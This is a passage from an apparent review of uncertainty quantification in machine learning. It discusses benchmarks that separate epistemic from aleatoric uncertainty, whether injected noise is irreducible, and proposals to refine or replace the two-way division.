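- Two coverage settings: training inputs from the whole range, or none from the fifth of inputs farthest from the centre.

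This gives 312 tasks, each repeated with ten random seeds. The noise variance was 0.2 to 0.5 times the variance of the function, and training sets had between 336 and 4,771 examples. They tuned each of 17 methods on the likelihood of held-out labels under its total variance, so the tuning did not reward splitting that variance correctly into epistemic and aleatoric parts.

The score was Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the order of the test inputs by a method's estimate matches their order by the true value. It is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The epistemic estimates scored between 0.16 and 0.69 against posterior risk, and the aleatoric estimates between 0.42 and 0.86 against the injected noise variance.

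The variational latent Gaussian process (VLGP) and SNGP-Het did best on both. VLGP uses one Gaussian process for the function and another for the log of the noise variance. SNGP-Het is a neural network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer and a noise head. DEUP and the evidential network came last.

Rank correlation ignores absolute size, so a method whose epistemic variances were all ten times too small could still score 1. Wizgall and colleagues chose this measure because many uses, such as picking cases for review, need only a reliable order. Prediction intervals also require the variances to be the right size.

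Every method's epistemic estimates agreed better with posterior variance than with posterior risk. This is unsurprising because most of the methods estimate a spread and have no term for the distance between their prediction and the posterior mean. All of them agreed only weakly with excess risk, partly because excess risk varies randomly even when the posterior variance is fixed. If the posterior is normal with variance v and the network predicts its mean exactly, the excess risk is v times the square of a standard normal variable. That square is below 0.016 in a tenth of cases and above 2.7 in another tenth, so even a perfect estimate of v would rank many inputs incorrectly by excess risk.

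Some of the differences between methods come from how Wizgall and colleagues had to run them. Without repeated labels, DEUP could not learn how the noise varied, so it subtracted the same constant at every input. Its epistemic ranking was therefore the same as its ranking by total error, noise included. Its error model also trained on only a fifth of each training set, between 67 and about 950 noisy labels. An experimenter who knows σ²(x) could subtract the right value at each input, but the benchmark did not include that version.

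The ensembles had ten members, and a variance computed from ten predictions is uncertain by almost half its value. Wizgall and colleagues calculate that this uncertainty alone limits the ensembles' rank correlation to roughly 0.7, compared with a limit of 0.97 for the 128 passes used for Monte Carlo dropout. VLGP and SNGP-Het calculate their variances by formula, so they have no such limit.

The choice of priors could also have favoured the Gaussian processes. Methods ranked higher on functions from a prior like their own, and tree-based methods gained about four places when the true functions were sums of trees. Still, the top three methods (the two winners and, in this comparison, an ordinary Gaussian process) and the bottom two were the same for all three families of functions. The random networks had a single hidden layer of 50 units, because sampling the posterior of a larger network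 takes too much computation. They gave smooth functions, which suit a Gaussian process, and functions from large networks might produce a different ranking.

Spectral normalization, which caps how much each layer can stretch its input, helps to explain why SNGP-Het did well. Deep kernel learning also puts a Gaussian process on top of a network, but it scored 0.38 against posterior risk where SNGP-Het scored 0.65. An unconstrained network can map inputs from unrelated regions to almost the same internal features, so its last layer cannot distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The cap helps to preserve the distances between inputs. When Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other network methods, it raised the score by about 0.10 for four that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, including DEUP and the evidential network. It did not help ensembles or dropout.

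### When both estimates rise together

To test whether a method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, many researchers check whether its two estimates are correlated. If the epistemic estimate is high exactly where the aleatoric one is, they conclude that both measure the same thing.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, in which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on image classification. Twelve of these produce a distribution over predictions, whose uncertainty can be split into epistemic and aleatoric parts with the entropy formula of Depeweg and colleagues. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that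 no existing approach separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

The true epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties can themselves be correlated. In the regression benchmark, the true noise variance and the true posterior variance had an average rank correlation of 0.42. Noisier labels leave the function less certain, so regions with high noise variance tend to have high posterior variance as well. A method that estimated both correctly would show the same correlation, so Wizgall and colleagues compare each method's correlation with the true one. The table gives some of their results.

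| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | True correlation, using posterior variance | True correlation, using posterior risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Evidential decision trees | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

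The last column varies because posterior risk depends on each method's own predictions. If the correct epistemic value is posterior variance, which most of these methods try to estimate, the ensemble's epistemic and aleatoric estimates were slightly less correlated than they should have been, and only the evidential methods in the table had correlations far above the true value. If it is posterior risk, every method's estimates were too correlated. The evidential decision trees ranked inputs identically by epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the second ranking adds no information. Their epistemic variance is their aleatoric variance divided by ν, which evidently varied too little to change the order.

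A low correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates does not show that they are accurate, since random numbers would also be uncorrelated. The ensemble's correlation was lower than VLGP's, but VLGP was closer to the truth on both kinds of uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (2025), which proposes a regression method, treats correlations nearer zero as better separation on three datasets where the true correlation is unknown. If the true correlation on any of them is near 0.4, estimates with zero correlation are wrong.

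Mucsányi and colleagues allowed for some unavoidable correlation, because ImageNet has fewer examples of ambiguous images and models should therefore know less about them. They put this correlation at 0.45 at most, by comparing the disagreement of human annotators with the models' own epistemic estimates. Random errors in those estimates would make the figure too low, and any label noise included in them would make it too high. Even so, the correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 are far above 0.45, so the regression result does not overturn their finding for the entropy formula on ImageNet. It does show that a high correlation alone is not enough to conclude that a method fails to separate the two uncertainties. As Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge, they studied only two datasets, both for classification, and mostly fully trained models, whose epistemic uncertainty may be small.

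### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The most common proxy test checks whether a method can pick out inputs unlike its training data. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library of uncertainty methods, explains that epistemic uncertainty should be higher for an input from a distribution the model has never seen, because that is the clearest case of ignorance. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Mucsányi and colleagues used this test for epistemic uncertainty, with blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. The best method is tuned on examples of such corruptions, and it lost its lead when the corruption became one step more severe.

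The straight line from the earlier sections shows a basic problem with the test. The training inputs run from 0 to 10, so an input of 20 is outside the range however many labels there are. The epistemic variance there is 0.0214 with one label per training input, but a thousand labels per input would reduce it to 0.00002. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the general argument that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even for inputs that remain unfamiliar, so even a perfect epistemic estimate would not solve the detection problem.

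Wizgall and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. They trained every method on white wines, described by 11 chemical measurements, and used its epistemic estimates to distinguish red wines from unseen white wines. Red wines are so chemically different that distance from the training data alone scores 0.98. The methods' ranking on this task agreed closely with their ranking on the main benchmark (0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 means unrelated ones).

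They then kept only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, 134 of each on average, so that distance no longer helped. The remaining red wines had unusual combinations of measurements, such as low sulfur dioxide with high acidity. Agreement with the benchmark fell to 0.64 for posterior risk and 0.49 for posterior variance. In the table, the true values and the last two columns come from tasks where the function was drawn from a Gaussian process.

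| Estimate | Detection, all wines | Detection, equal distance | Median for red ÷ median for white, equal distance | Agreement with true posterior variance, allowing for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| True posterior variance | 0.986 | 0.643 | 1.36 | 1 |

The true posterior variance was 36% higher for the red wines than for the white wines, so a good estimate should also have been higher. The ensemble's estimate rose and VLGP's hardly changed, but VLGP followed the variation among the white wines far more closely than the ensemble did. On the Gaussian process tasks alone, the ensemble's detection score was 0.645, almost the same as the score for the true posterior variance, although its estimates agreed poorly with the true values. A classifier trained to tell the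 two colours apart scored 0.954, so most of the difference between red and white wine has little to do with uncertainty about f. Wizgall and colleagues caution that this is one pair of datasets and a small matched sample.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found similar instability in classification. Of several epistemic measures, mutual information usually detected unfamiliar images best, but the result could depend on which unfamiliar images were used.

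### Testing against human labels

In concurrent work, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) avoid priors by using datasets in which many people labelled each image. They use the distribution of these labels in place of the true label distribution, so they can calculate the excess risk of a model's prediction, which they call regret, for every image. They then reject the images to which a method assigns the highest epistemic uncertainty and measure the average regret of the rest. If the method's estimates are good, this average falls quickly as more images are rejected.

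Wizgall and colleagues object to excess risk because a prediction may be right by luck. That objection is weaker here because the score averages over thousands of images, so the luck partly cancels. However, this approach needs repeated labels, and its reference is estimated from a sample. CIFAR-10H, a relabelled set of CIFAR-10 images, has roughly 50 answers per image, so the estimated share of people choosing a class can have a standard error of up to 0.07.

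Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10H by this regret test and by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 when the unfamiliar images resembled the training set and 0.04 when they did not. Chance does not explain the disagreement, since repeating the regret test with a different random seed gave nearly the same ranking (0.93). The two tests agreed better, at 0.64 and 0.47, on photographs of faces labelled with guessed ages, which is the closest of their datasets to regression.

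Paplhám and colleagues also calculated the true aleatoric and epistemic values on CIFAR-10H and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between them. The strong correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 could therefore be largely genuine, although Paplhám and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty as a model's actual error, and Mucsányi and colleagues as the disagreement among its predictions. On such a dataset, even a method that separated the two perfectly would give strongly correlated estimates, much like a method that did not separate them at all.

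A one-dimensional regression problem shows why the tests disagree even without estimation error. Paplhám and colleagues adapted the Rossellini function, an oscillating curve that Jiménez and colleagues also used. They used known noise that grows towards the right and removed most of the training data from a stretch in the middle. They then fitted a curve and calculated the best possible score for each task. Minimising total error requires rejecting inputs on the noisy right, while minimising regret requires rejecting inputs where the fitted curve is wrong. Detecting unfamiliar inputs requires flagging the stretch with little data, and the ideal score for this is the ratio of two input densities, which does not involve the labels.

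Choosing which data to label next requires yet another score. Paplhám and colleagues used the true regret to choose which images to label. On the collection of eight image datasets, the gain was close to that of random choice or worse, and simple scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally did better. On the face photographs, regret beat random choice by 3% to 8% but generally did worse than the simple scores. Labeling an input with a large error may do little for the model as a whole if such errors are rare or hard to correct with one more label.

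## Is injected noise irreducible?

Every test in the last two sections takes the injected variance σ² as the correct aleatoric value, on the grounds that no amount of training data would help a network predict the noise. But the noise came from a computer program, a pseudo-random number generator, which computes each draw by a fixed rule from a starting number called the seed. Someone who has the program, the seed and the order of the draws can compute the error in every label, including labels not yet generated. If they also know f, they can predict the next label exactly.

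With σ = 0.1, the next label has a variance of 0.01 for the network and zero for someone who knows the seed. Both figures are correct, and the aleatoric variance is 0.01 because it is calculated given f and the noise distribution but not the seed.

Injected noise from a seeded generator may not count as random. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, as the philosopher Icard explains, an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. A few lines of code and the seed completely describe a list of 90,000 injected errors, even though the list looks patternless. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so someone who knew f and the order of the draws could try them all and identify the right one from a few exact labels. A network trained by gradient descent on pairs of x and y could not realistically do this.

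### Fresh, frozen and hidden-variable noise

Whether ordinary data collection removes the noise depends on how the experimenter adds it. Suppose in each case that σ² = 0.01 and that a learner predicts the next label at an input x.

With *fresh noise*, the experimenter draws a new error at every measurement, as in most of the examples so far. Repeated measurement at x determines f(x), but the next label still has a variance of 0.01 around it. Measuring other inputs helps only with learning f. Redrawing the noise on every pass through the training set is also repeated measurement, since after 100 passes the network has been trained on 100 different labels at each input.

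Noise is frozen when the experimenter draws one error per input and reuses it, for example by deriving the seed from the input. A single measurement at x then reveals every future label at x. It gives much less information about f(x), because repeated measurements all contain the same error and averaging them does not reduce it. If f is smooth, measurements at other inputs can reveal f but not the error at x, so the label at an unmeasured input still has a variance of 0.01.

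Frozen noise can also make the lack-of-fit test described earlier reject the true function. If f is a straight line and each of the 11 inputs has ten copies of its label, the pure error is exactly zero while the lack-of-fit term averages 0.1, ten times σ², so the test rejects the true line every time. In a sense this is right, because the labels now follow the line plus a fixed list of errors.

*Noise from a hidden variable.* Suppose one of two instruments reads 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, and a technician picks one at random for each measurement without recording which. The labels again have variance 0.01 around f(x). Taking more measurements does not reduce this variance. If the technician starts recording the instrument, the learner can estimate the two offsets and remove the noise.

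The table gives the variance of the next label at x for a learner who has already worked out f.

| Noise | After repeated measurement at x | After measuring many other inputs | After recording one more variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01, unless the variable reveals the draw |
| Frozen | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01, unless the variable reveals the draw |
| Hidden instrument | 0.01, or 0 if the instrument stays the same | 0.01 | 0 |

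If a dataset has only one label per input, fresh and frozen noise look the same. A Gaussian process also gives the same predictions of f for both, since each adds σ² to the variance of every training label. They differ only when someone measures the same input twice, which rarely happens in neural network benchmark datasets.

### Does the answer depend on the model?

On one long-standing view, whether noise is aleatoric depends on the modeller and not on the noise itself. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on risk in engineering, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and as aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. The hidden-instrument noise would then be aleatory for an analyst who has only the table of readings, and epistemic for one who can ask the technician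 to keep a log.

The choice affects calculations as well as vocabulary. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make events dependent, and that analysts who misclassify the uncertainty may overlook this dependence. Suppose an analyst averages 100 readings at x. If the technician picks an instrument at random each time, the average has an error variance of 0.0001. If the same unknown instrument took all 100, every reading shares its error, so the variance is still 0.01.

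Hüllermeier and Waegeman carry the idea over to machine learning. They define a learning problem by its inputs, outputs, candidate functions and the probability distribution of the data. "Reducible" has a clear meaning only while these stay fixed, because a learner who can change them can also change the type of uncertainty. In their example, two classes of points overlap along a single feature, so even a perfect model would misclassify some of them. Adding a second feature separates the classes completely and removes the aleatoric uncertainty.

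They add that, in general, extra features lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data. In regression this is often true but not always. For the least-squares line with 11 labels, the average epistemic variance is 0.01 × 2/11 = 0.0018. If an extra variable explains a fifth of the noise variance, the noise variance falls to 0.008 and the epistemic variance rises to 0.008 × 3/11 = 0.0022. If it explains half, the epistemic variance falls to 0.0014, because the reduction in noise outweighs the effect of the extra parameter. Epistemic variance is more likely to rise with a neural network, which may have to learn how the new variable interacts with all the others.

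A related argument separates the source of an uncertainty from whether anyone can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) points out that annotators' answers vary when their instructions are vague. This variation belongs to the data, so many researchers would call it irreducible, but whoever runs the project can reduce it by writing better instructions. Injected noise also belongs to the data, and an experimenter who saved the added errors can subtract them.

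Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, considers the extreme case of this dependence on features. If the universe is deterministic and choosing the features is part of choosing the model, there is no aleatoric uncertainty, and any spread comes from badly chosen features. In practice, nobody can measure the state of every object in the universe, so some spread always remains. Dewolf leaves open whether aleatoric uncertainty should be absolute or relative to the chosen features.

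### Randomness as a feature of the world

The opposing view is that some randomness exists whatever anyone knows or chooses to model. Philosophers call a probability of this kind an objective chance. The usual candidates come from quantum mechanics. In some versions of the theory, a particle's wave function, which determines where it is likely to be found, collapses at random into a narrower one. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, writes that the existence and value of such chances are "a matter of objective fact". If one of these versions is true, some measurement noise is irreducible, however many variables anyone records. But Loewer also notes that other versions are completely deterministic, so physics has not settled the question.

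Seeded noise is deterministic, and many philosophers have held that deterministic processes have no objective chances except zero and one. Loewer cites Karl Popper and David Lewis for this view and gives an argument for it. If the laws are deterministic, then the laws and the initial conditions together imply every later fact. Anyone who knew them all could predict everything, so probabilities can only measure our ignorance of the initial conditions. For injected noise, the program corresponds to the laws and the seed to the initial conditions, so an experimenter who knows both can predict every noise value.

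Lewis's Principal Principle leads to the same conclusion. *Some Basic Principles About Chance*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises it as the rule that people who know the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident in it. In Loewer's presentation, learning more about the past or the laws should not change this confidence. But the seed is a fact about the past, and learning it changes the confidence that an error will fall between −0.1 and 0.1 from 68% to either zero or 100%. So 68% cannot have been a chance in Lewis's sense.

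The main argument on the other side is that ignorance cannot explain physical events. Loewer's example is an ice cube in warm water. Some arrangements of the molecules would make it grow, and physicists explain why it melts by saying that such arrangements are extremely improbable. That probability could not explain the melting if it only described what the physicists don't know. *Deterministic Chance* argues that probabilities in a deterministic world can be accepted as genuine chances if they play the role of chances, and Emery's *Chance and Determinism* reports that philosophers increasingly accept chances of this kind. On this view, a variance of 0.01 could be an objective property of the generator, since it explains why thousands of squared errors average about 0.01.

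Engineers sometimes take a middle position. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) treat the wind on a building as truly random. But they note that its statistics come from historical records, so any model of that randomness is uncertain and improves with more data. An experimenter who injects noise with a known variance σ² avoids this problem.

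The philosophical dispute over whether the noise is truly random makes no difference to how well a network can do. For a network that receives only x, the noise variance is 0.01 whether the errors come from a seeded program or from quantum measurements. The dispute does matter for the word "irreducible", which accurately describes the network's situation but may not describe the noise.

### Nine definitions and one kind of noise

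Researchers have turned these intuitions into different formulas. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, collect nine approaches and show that some contradict each other. Frozen noise makes the differences clear. The table assumes that the learner fits only smooth functions, has plenty of training data, and must predict the label at an unmeasured input surrounded by measured ones.

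| Approach | Frozen noise at the new input |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uncertainty is how many models the learner thinks fit the data | Aleatoric, since few smooth functions still fit |
| Epistemic uncertainty is how much those models disagree | Aleatoric, since they agree |
| Epistemic uncertainty is high far from the training data | Aleatoric, since the data are close |
| Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part | Depends on the definition of the aleatoric part |
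| Aleatoric uncertainty is the error of the best model in the chosen class, given infinite data | Aleatoric |
| Aleatoric uncertainty is the true variance of the label at each input | Epistemic, since that variance is zero |
| The terms tell others which uncertainties a practitioner intends to reduce | Aleatoric, unless the practitioner plans to measure that input |
| Sources of uncertainty matter more than the two terms | No classification |
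| Each task needs its own uncertainty estimate | No classification |

The first three approaches define only epistemic uncertainty, so the noise is aleatoric by elimination. If the learner could also fit jagged functions, the candidates would give different values for the frozen error at the new input, and the noise would be epistemic under the definition based on disagreement. With fresh noise, both definitions of aleatoric uncertainty give 0.01 if the model class contains f.

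When the model class does not contain f, the two definitions of aleatoric uncertainty give different values even for fresh noise. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a slightly bent function, the best line has an average squared misfit of 0.002. The aleatoric uncertainty is 0.010 if it means the variance of the label at each input, and 0.012 if it means the error of the best line, which more data cannot reduce.

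The definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner who has concluded that the probability of some label is either 0 or 1 but cannot tell which. The two remaining models disagree as much as possible, so epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of models that remain.

### Young's construction

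Young turned one of these conflicts into a proof, using the hidden-coin example from the discussion of ensembles. In its simplest version, the labels that depend on the coin contain no noise:

1. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Before any data collection, someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result.
2. At input 0, each label is the result of a new fair toss, unrelated to the hidden coin.
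3. At input 1, every label equals the result of the hidden coin.
4. All the training data come from input 0, and the learner has to predict the label at input 1.

The training labels have the same distribution whichever way the hidden coin fell, so they contain no information about the coin. The learner's probabilities for the label at input 1 stay at 50:50 however many examples it sees. Its total uncertainty about that label is the entropy of a fair coin, log 2, or about 0.693 nats.

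The standard measure counts as aleatoric whatever part of this total would remain if the learner knew the hidden fact, here the result of the coin. None would remain, so the whole 0.693 is epistemic. More data from input 0 never reduce it, but a single label from input 1 reduces it to zero.

Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both of the field's usual definitions of epistemic uncertainty. All the uncertainty here is epistemic if that means the mutual-information term, but none of it is if that means the part that vanishes with more training data. Under the second definition, a two-way division would have to call all of it aleatoric, although the aleatoric part is zero.

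In the earlier regression example, where f(x) is either 0.8 or 1.2 and σ² = 0.01, the epistemic variance at x stays at 0.04 no matter how many labels the learner collects at other inputs. One label at x would reduce it to about 0.003 on average, because the two possible values are four noise standard deviations apart. The variance of the injected noise is 0.01 in both cases.

The result can also hold when input 1 is rare in the training set rather than absent. In the noisy version, where labels at input 1 match the hidden coin 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.368 nats. Ten labels from input 1 would reduce it to at most 0.006. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, more training data eventually remove the uncertainty, but Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of it remains after 7,800 training examples.

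Training data from outside the region of the prediction can even increase the epistemic measure. Young compared two candidate Gaussian processes that behave identically between −3 and 3, where the training inputs lay, and differ beyond that range in how widely the function varies. For a prediction at x = 4, the measure rose from 0.0115 nats with two training examples to 0.0145 with 32. The extra examples sharpened each candidate's prediction at x = 4, so a label there would have given more information about which candidate was right.

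In a smaller example, aleatoric uncertainty becomes epistemic. Suppose a label and a hidden coin are independent fair tosses. Knowing the coin would not help to predict the label, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. Then a sensor reports whether the two match. The label is still 50:50, but knowing the coin would now reveal it, so the same log 2 of uncertainty is entirely epistemic.

Young therefore proposes three classes:

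- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the hidden fact is known.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source as the training data.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

How injected noise is classified depends on what counts as the hidden fact. If the hidden fact is only the function f, the noise is aleatoric. If it also includes the frozen errors, and the inputs vary continuously, the noise at a new input x is mechanism-reducible, because randomly drawn inputs will practically never land exactly on x but measuring there removes the noise. If it includes the seed, even fresh noise is epistemic, and a learner with enough computing power could remove it using ordinary training labels. Young's classes sort uncertainties by which data would reduce them, but the modeller still has to decide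 what the hidden fact is, much as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued.

One could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young replies that this gives up the definition as usually stated, because one then has to specify which data, and doing so leads to the three classes. If any data are allowed, the definition by reducibility becomes the same as the mutual-information measure, and the contradiction disappears.

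Young also argues that the literal definition is "rarely defended and routinely operationalized", and that what researchers do matters more than what they would say if asked. Some active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data of the same kind, and some papers validate an estimate of it by showing that the estimate shrinks as the dataset grows. In evidential regression, the formula for epistemic uncertainty makes it shrink as the count of virtual observations grows.

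The reply is convincing for validation tests, where a correct estimate can fail because it does not shrink. It is less convincing for active learning in general, since a system that can request labels outside the training distribution could request the one at input 1. Young's contradiction also depends on reading Kendall and Gal's phrase "given enough data" as more data from the training distribution, which the phrase does not specify.

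## Should the two-way division be kept?

Young keeps the term "epistemic" but subdivides the uncertainty it covers. Other critics would stop using "epistemic" and "aleatoric" as names for parts of a model's uncertainty. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that researchers need more concepts than these two terms can express.

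### Several quantities under two names

According to Bickford Smith and colleagues, researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" for at least four things: the scatter in the training data, the scatter in the evaluation data, the scatter a model predicts now, and the scatter it would predict after unlimited further data. For the straight line fitted to a slightly bent function, these four quantities all differ. For example, if the experimenter tests the line with a better instrument, the noise variance might be σ² = 0.01 in the training labels and 0.0025 in the evaluation data.

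| Quantity that authors call aleatoric | Variance |
|---|---|
| Scatter of the training labels around f | 0.01 |
| Scatter of the test labels around f | 0.0025 |
| Noise the model estimates from 11 labels (on average) | 0.0101 |
| Noise the model would estimate from unlimited labels at those inputs | 0.012 |

It is sensible to score a noise estimate against the injected σ², which is the definition in the first row. But a paper that defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains after unlimited data is using the definition in the last row, and should count 0.012 as correct.

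The word "epistemic" also covers several quantities. Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's weights, the expected information gain about those weights from the next label, and the fall in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. These can differ greatly. For example, if a model predicts (w₁ + w₂)x, data at nonzero inputs determine the sum of the weights but never the individual weights, so the model can remain very unsure of its weights while its predictions are almost certain.

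### Starting from the decision

Their replacement starts with an action, an unknown quantity and a loss that measures how bad each action is for each value of the unknown. A model's uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss of any action, calculated from the model's own probabilities. If the action is to predict one number and the loss is squared error, the best action is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to report a distribution and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy.

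Other decisions call for other measures of uncertainty. Suppose an operator must say whether the next label will exceed 1.5, and all wrong answers are equally bad. At two inputs the predictive variance is 0.0132, but the mean prediction is 1.0 at one and 1.45 at the other. The operator's chance of being wrong is less than one in 100,000 at the first input and about 33% at the second. No split of the variance would show the operator which input needs attention. Kirchhof and colleagues take a similar view, calling the strict dichotomy "detrimental for many practical tasks".

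Bickford Smith and colleagues define what is reducible using the expected uncertainty reduction, which is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after m more labels are collected under a stated policy. As m goes to infinity, this quantity gives the reducible part of the total uncertainty, and the rest is irreducible. The definition needs a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data, but no posterior over weights, so it also applies to a single ordinary network. The reduction can be negative because new data sometimes make a model less certain.

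For the least-squares line with known σ² and squared error, the calculation is exact before anyone collects new labels, because the variance does not depend on their values. At x = 10 the total predictive variance is 0.0132. One more label at each of the 11 inputs would remove 0.0016 of it, and unlimited labels would remove 0.0032. The latter equals the epistemic variance from the earlier sections, so the new and old definitions agree here.

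Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that this agreement requires a Bayesian model that can represent the truth, exact updating, and training inputs that densely cover the whole input space. Otherwise the answer depends on the policy, as in the example where only labels at x could show whether f(x) was 0.8 or 1.2. They also advise against putting much weight on the infinite-data split, because real datasets are finite. The reduction in uncertainty expected from the next fifty labels is more useful, though estimating it usually requires simulating those labels with the model.

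### The case for keeping the words

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier (2026) defend the division in a paper whose title calls it "meaningful and indispensable". Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) summarise the argument in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* and quote its central claim, that the alleged failures are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, Sale and colleagues hold that what counts as reducible depends on the stated modelling set-up, so the same uncertainty can be epistemic in one set-up and aleatoric in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics have found faults in certain formulas, or in assumptions that authors left unstated, and these faults don't undermine the distinction.

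I think the best thing to say for this position is that relative concepts are common and useful.

 Accountants treat rent as a fixed cost over a month and a variable one over ten years, and nobody proposes to abolish fixed costs.

Several recent papers share the relative reading without joining the dispute. *JUCAL* (2026), on calibrating classifiers, keeps both terms and treats measuring additional features as reformulating the problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary "a modeling decision about where to stop refining" and adds a further category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and model class are adequate. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) also want a third source, uncertainty about the domain. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts the relative reading for a die roll but argues that it has clear limits in fundamental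 physics.

The two sides disagree less about reducibility than their titles suggest. Bickford Smith and colleagues define it relative to a policy for collecting data, and Sale and colleagues define it relative to a modelling set-up, a similar but broader notion. The defence of the two-way division works well against the complaint that authors attach several formulas to each term, since authors could agree on one formula and state their set-up. It works less well against the complaint that two terms cannot also cover how accurate a model is or how scattered the test data are. A defender can answer that accuracy was never a kind of uncertainty, but then the two terms cannot cover everything researchers have used them for.

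### Reducible by which resource?

Alamri and colleagues take a position between the two. They regard the question of whether uncertainty is reducible as incomplete until someone specifies which resource will increase (data, model capacity or computation). Learning theory already divides excess risk in this way. Estimation error comes from having finite data, approximation error from a model class that does not contain the true function, and optimisation error from stopping short of the best fit to the training data.

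One test of the idea used a classification problem with two inputs, a curved boundary and known true probabilities. Networks trained on few examples were overconfident, and more data made them less certain while bringing them closer to the truth. Networks with only one or two units per hidden layer stayed more uncertain than the truth even with 20,000 examples. If noise is defined as what more data cannot remove, this excess uncertainty would count as aleatoric, but widening the network removed it. The same happens in regression with the bent function, where replacing the line with a quadratic curve would lower the long-run noise estimate from 0.012 to 0.010.

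Alamri and colleagues also prove that the expected uncertainty reduction is a special case of their scheme. It corresponds to the estimation part, averaged over inputs, when the extra data are unlimited, come from the training distribution, and lead the learner to the best model in its class.

### More labels or a better sensor?

Someone who has fitted the least-squares line to its 11 labels with σ² = 0.01 can either measure every input a second time or buy a sensor with half the noise variance. Suppose that if they buy the sensor, they discard the old labels and use it both to remeasure the 11 inputs and to take the reading they want to predict. With leverage h(x), the predictive variance is σ²(1 + h) now, σ²(1 + h/2) with the second labels, and σ²(1 + h)/2 with the new sensor.

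| Input x | Now | Two labels at every input | Better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0109 | 0.0105 | 0.0055 |
| 10 | 0.0132 | 0.0116 | 0.0066 |
| 20 | 0.0314 | 0.0207 | 0.0157 |

The second labels cut the variance by about 12% at x = 10 and 34% at x = 20. The sensor halves it everywhere, because the noise enters both terms. If a firm makes 1,000 predictions at x = 10 and loses $100 for each unit of squared error, its expected loss is $1,318 now, $1,159 with the labels and $659 with the sensor. It should therefore pay at most $159 for the labels or $659 for the sensor.

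The firm can do this calculation without classifying any uncertainty, because it needs only the total variance after each action and a price. The answer also depends on details that the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric" leave out. If the firm cares only about x = 20 and can take its 11 extra labels there, the variance falls to 0.0109, which is lower than with the sensor. If it wants to know f(x) itself instead of the next reading, the noise in that reading no longer matters. The labels and the sensor then both leave a variance of σ²h/2, so the cheaper one is the better choice.

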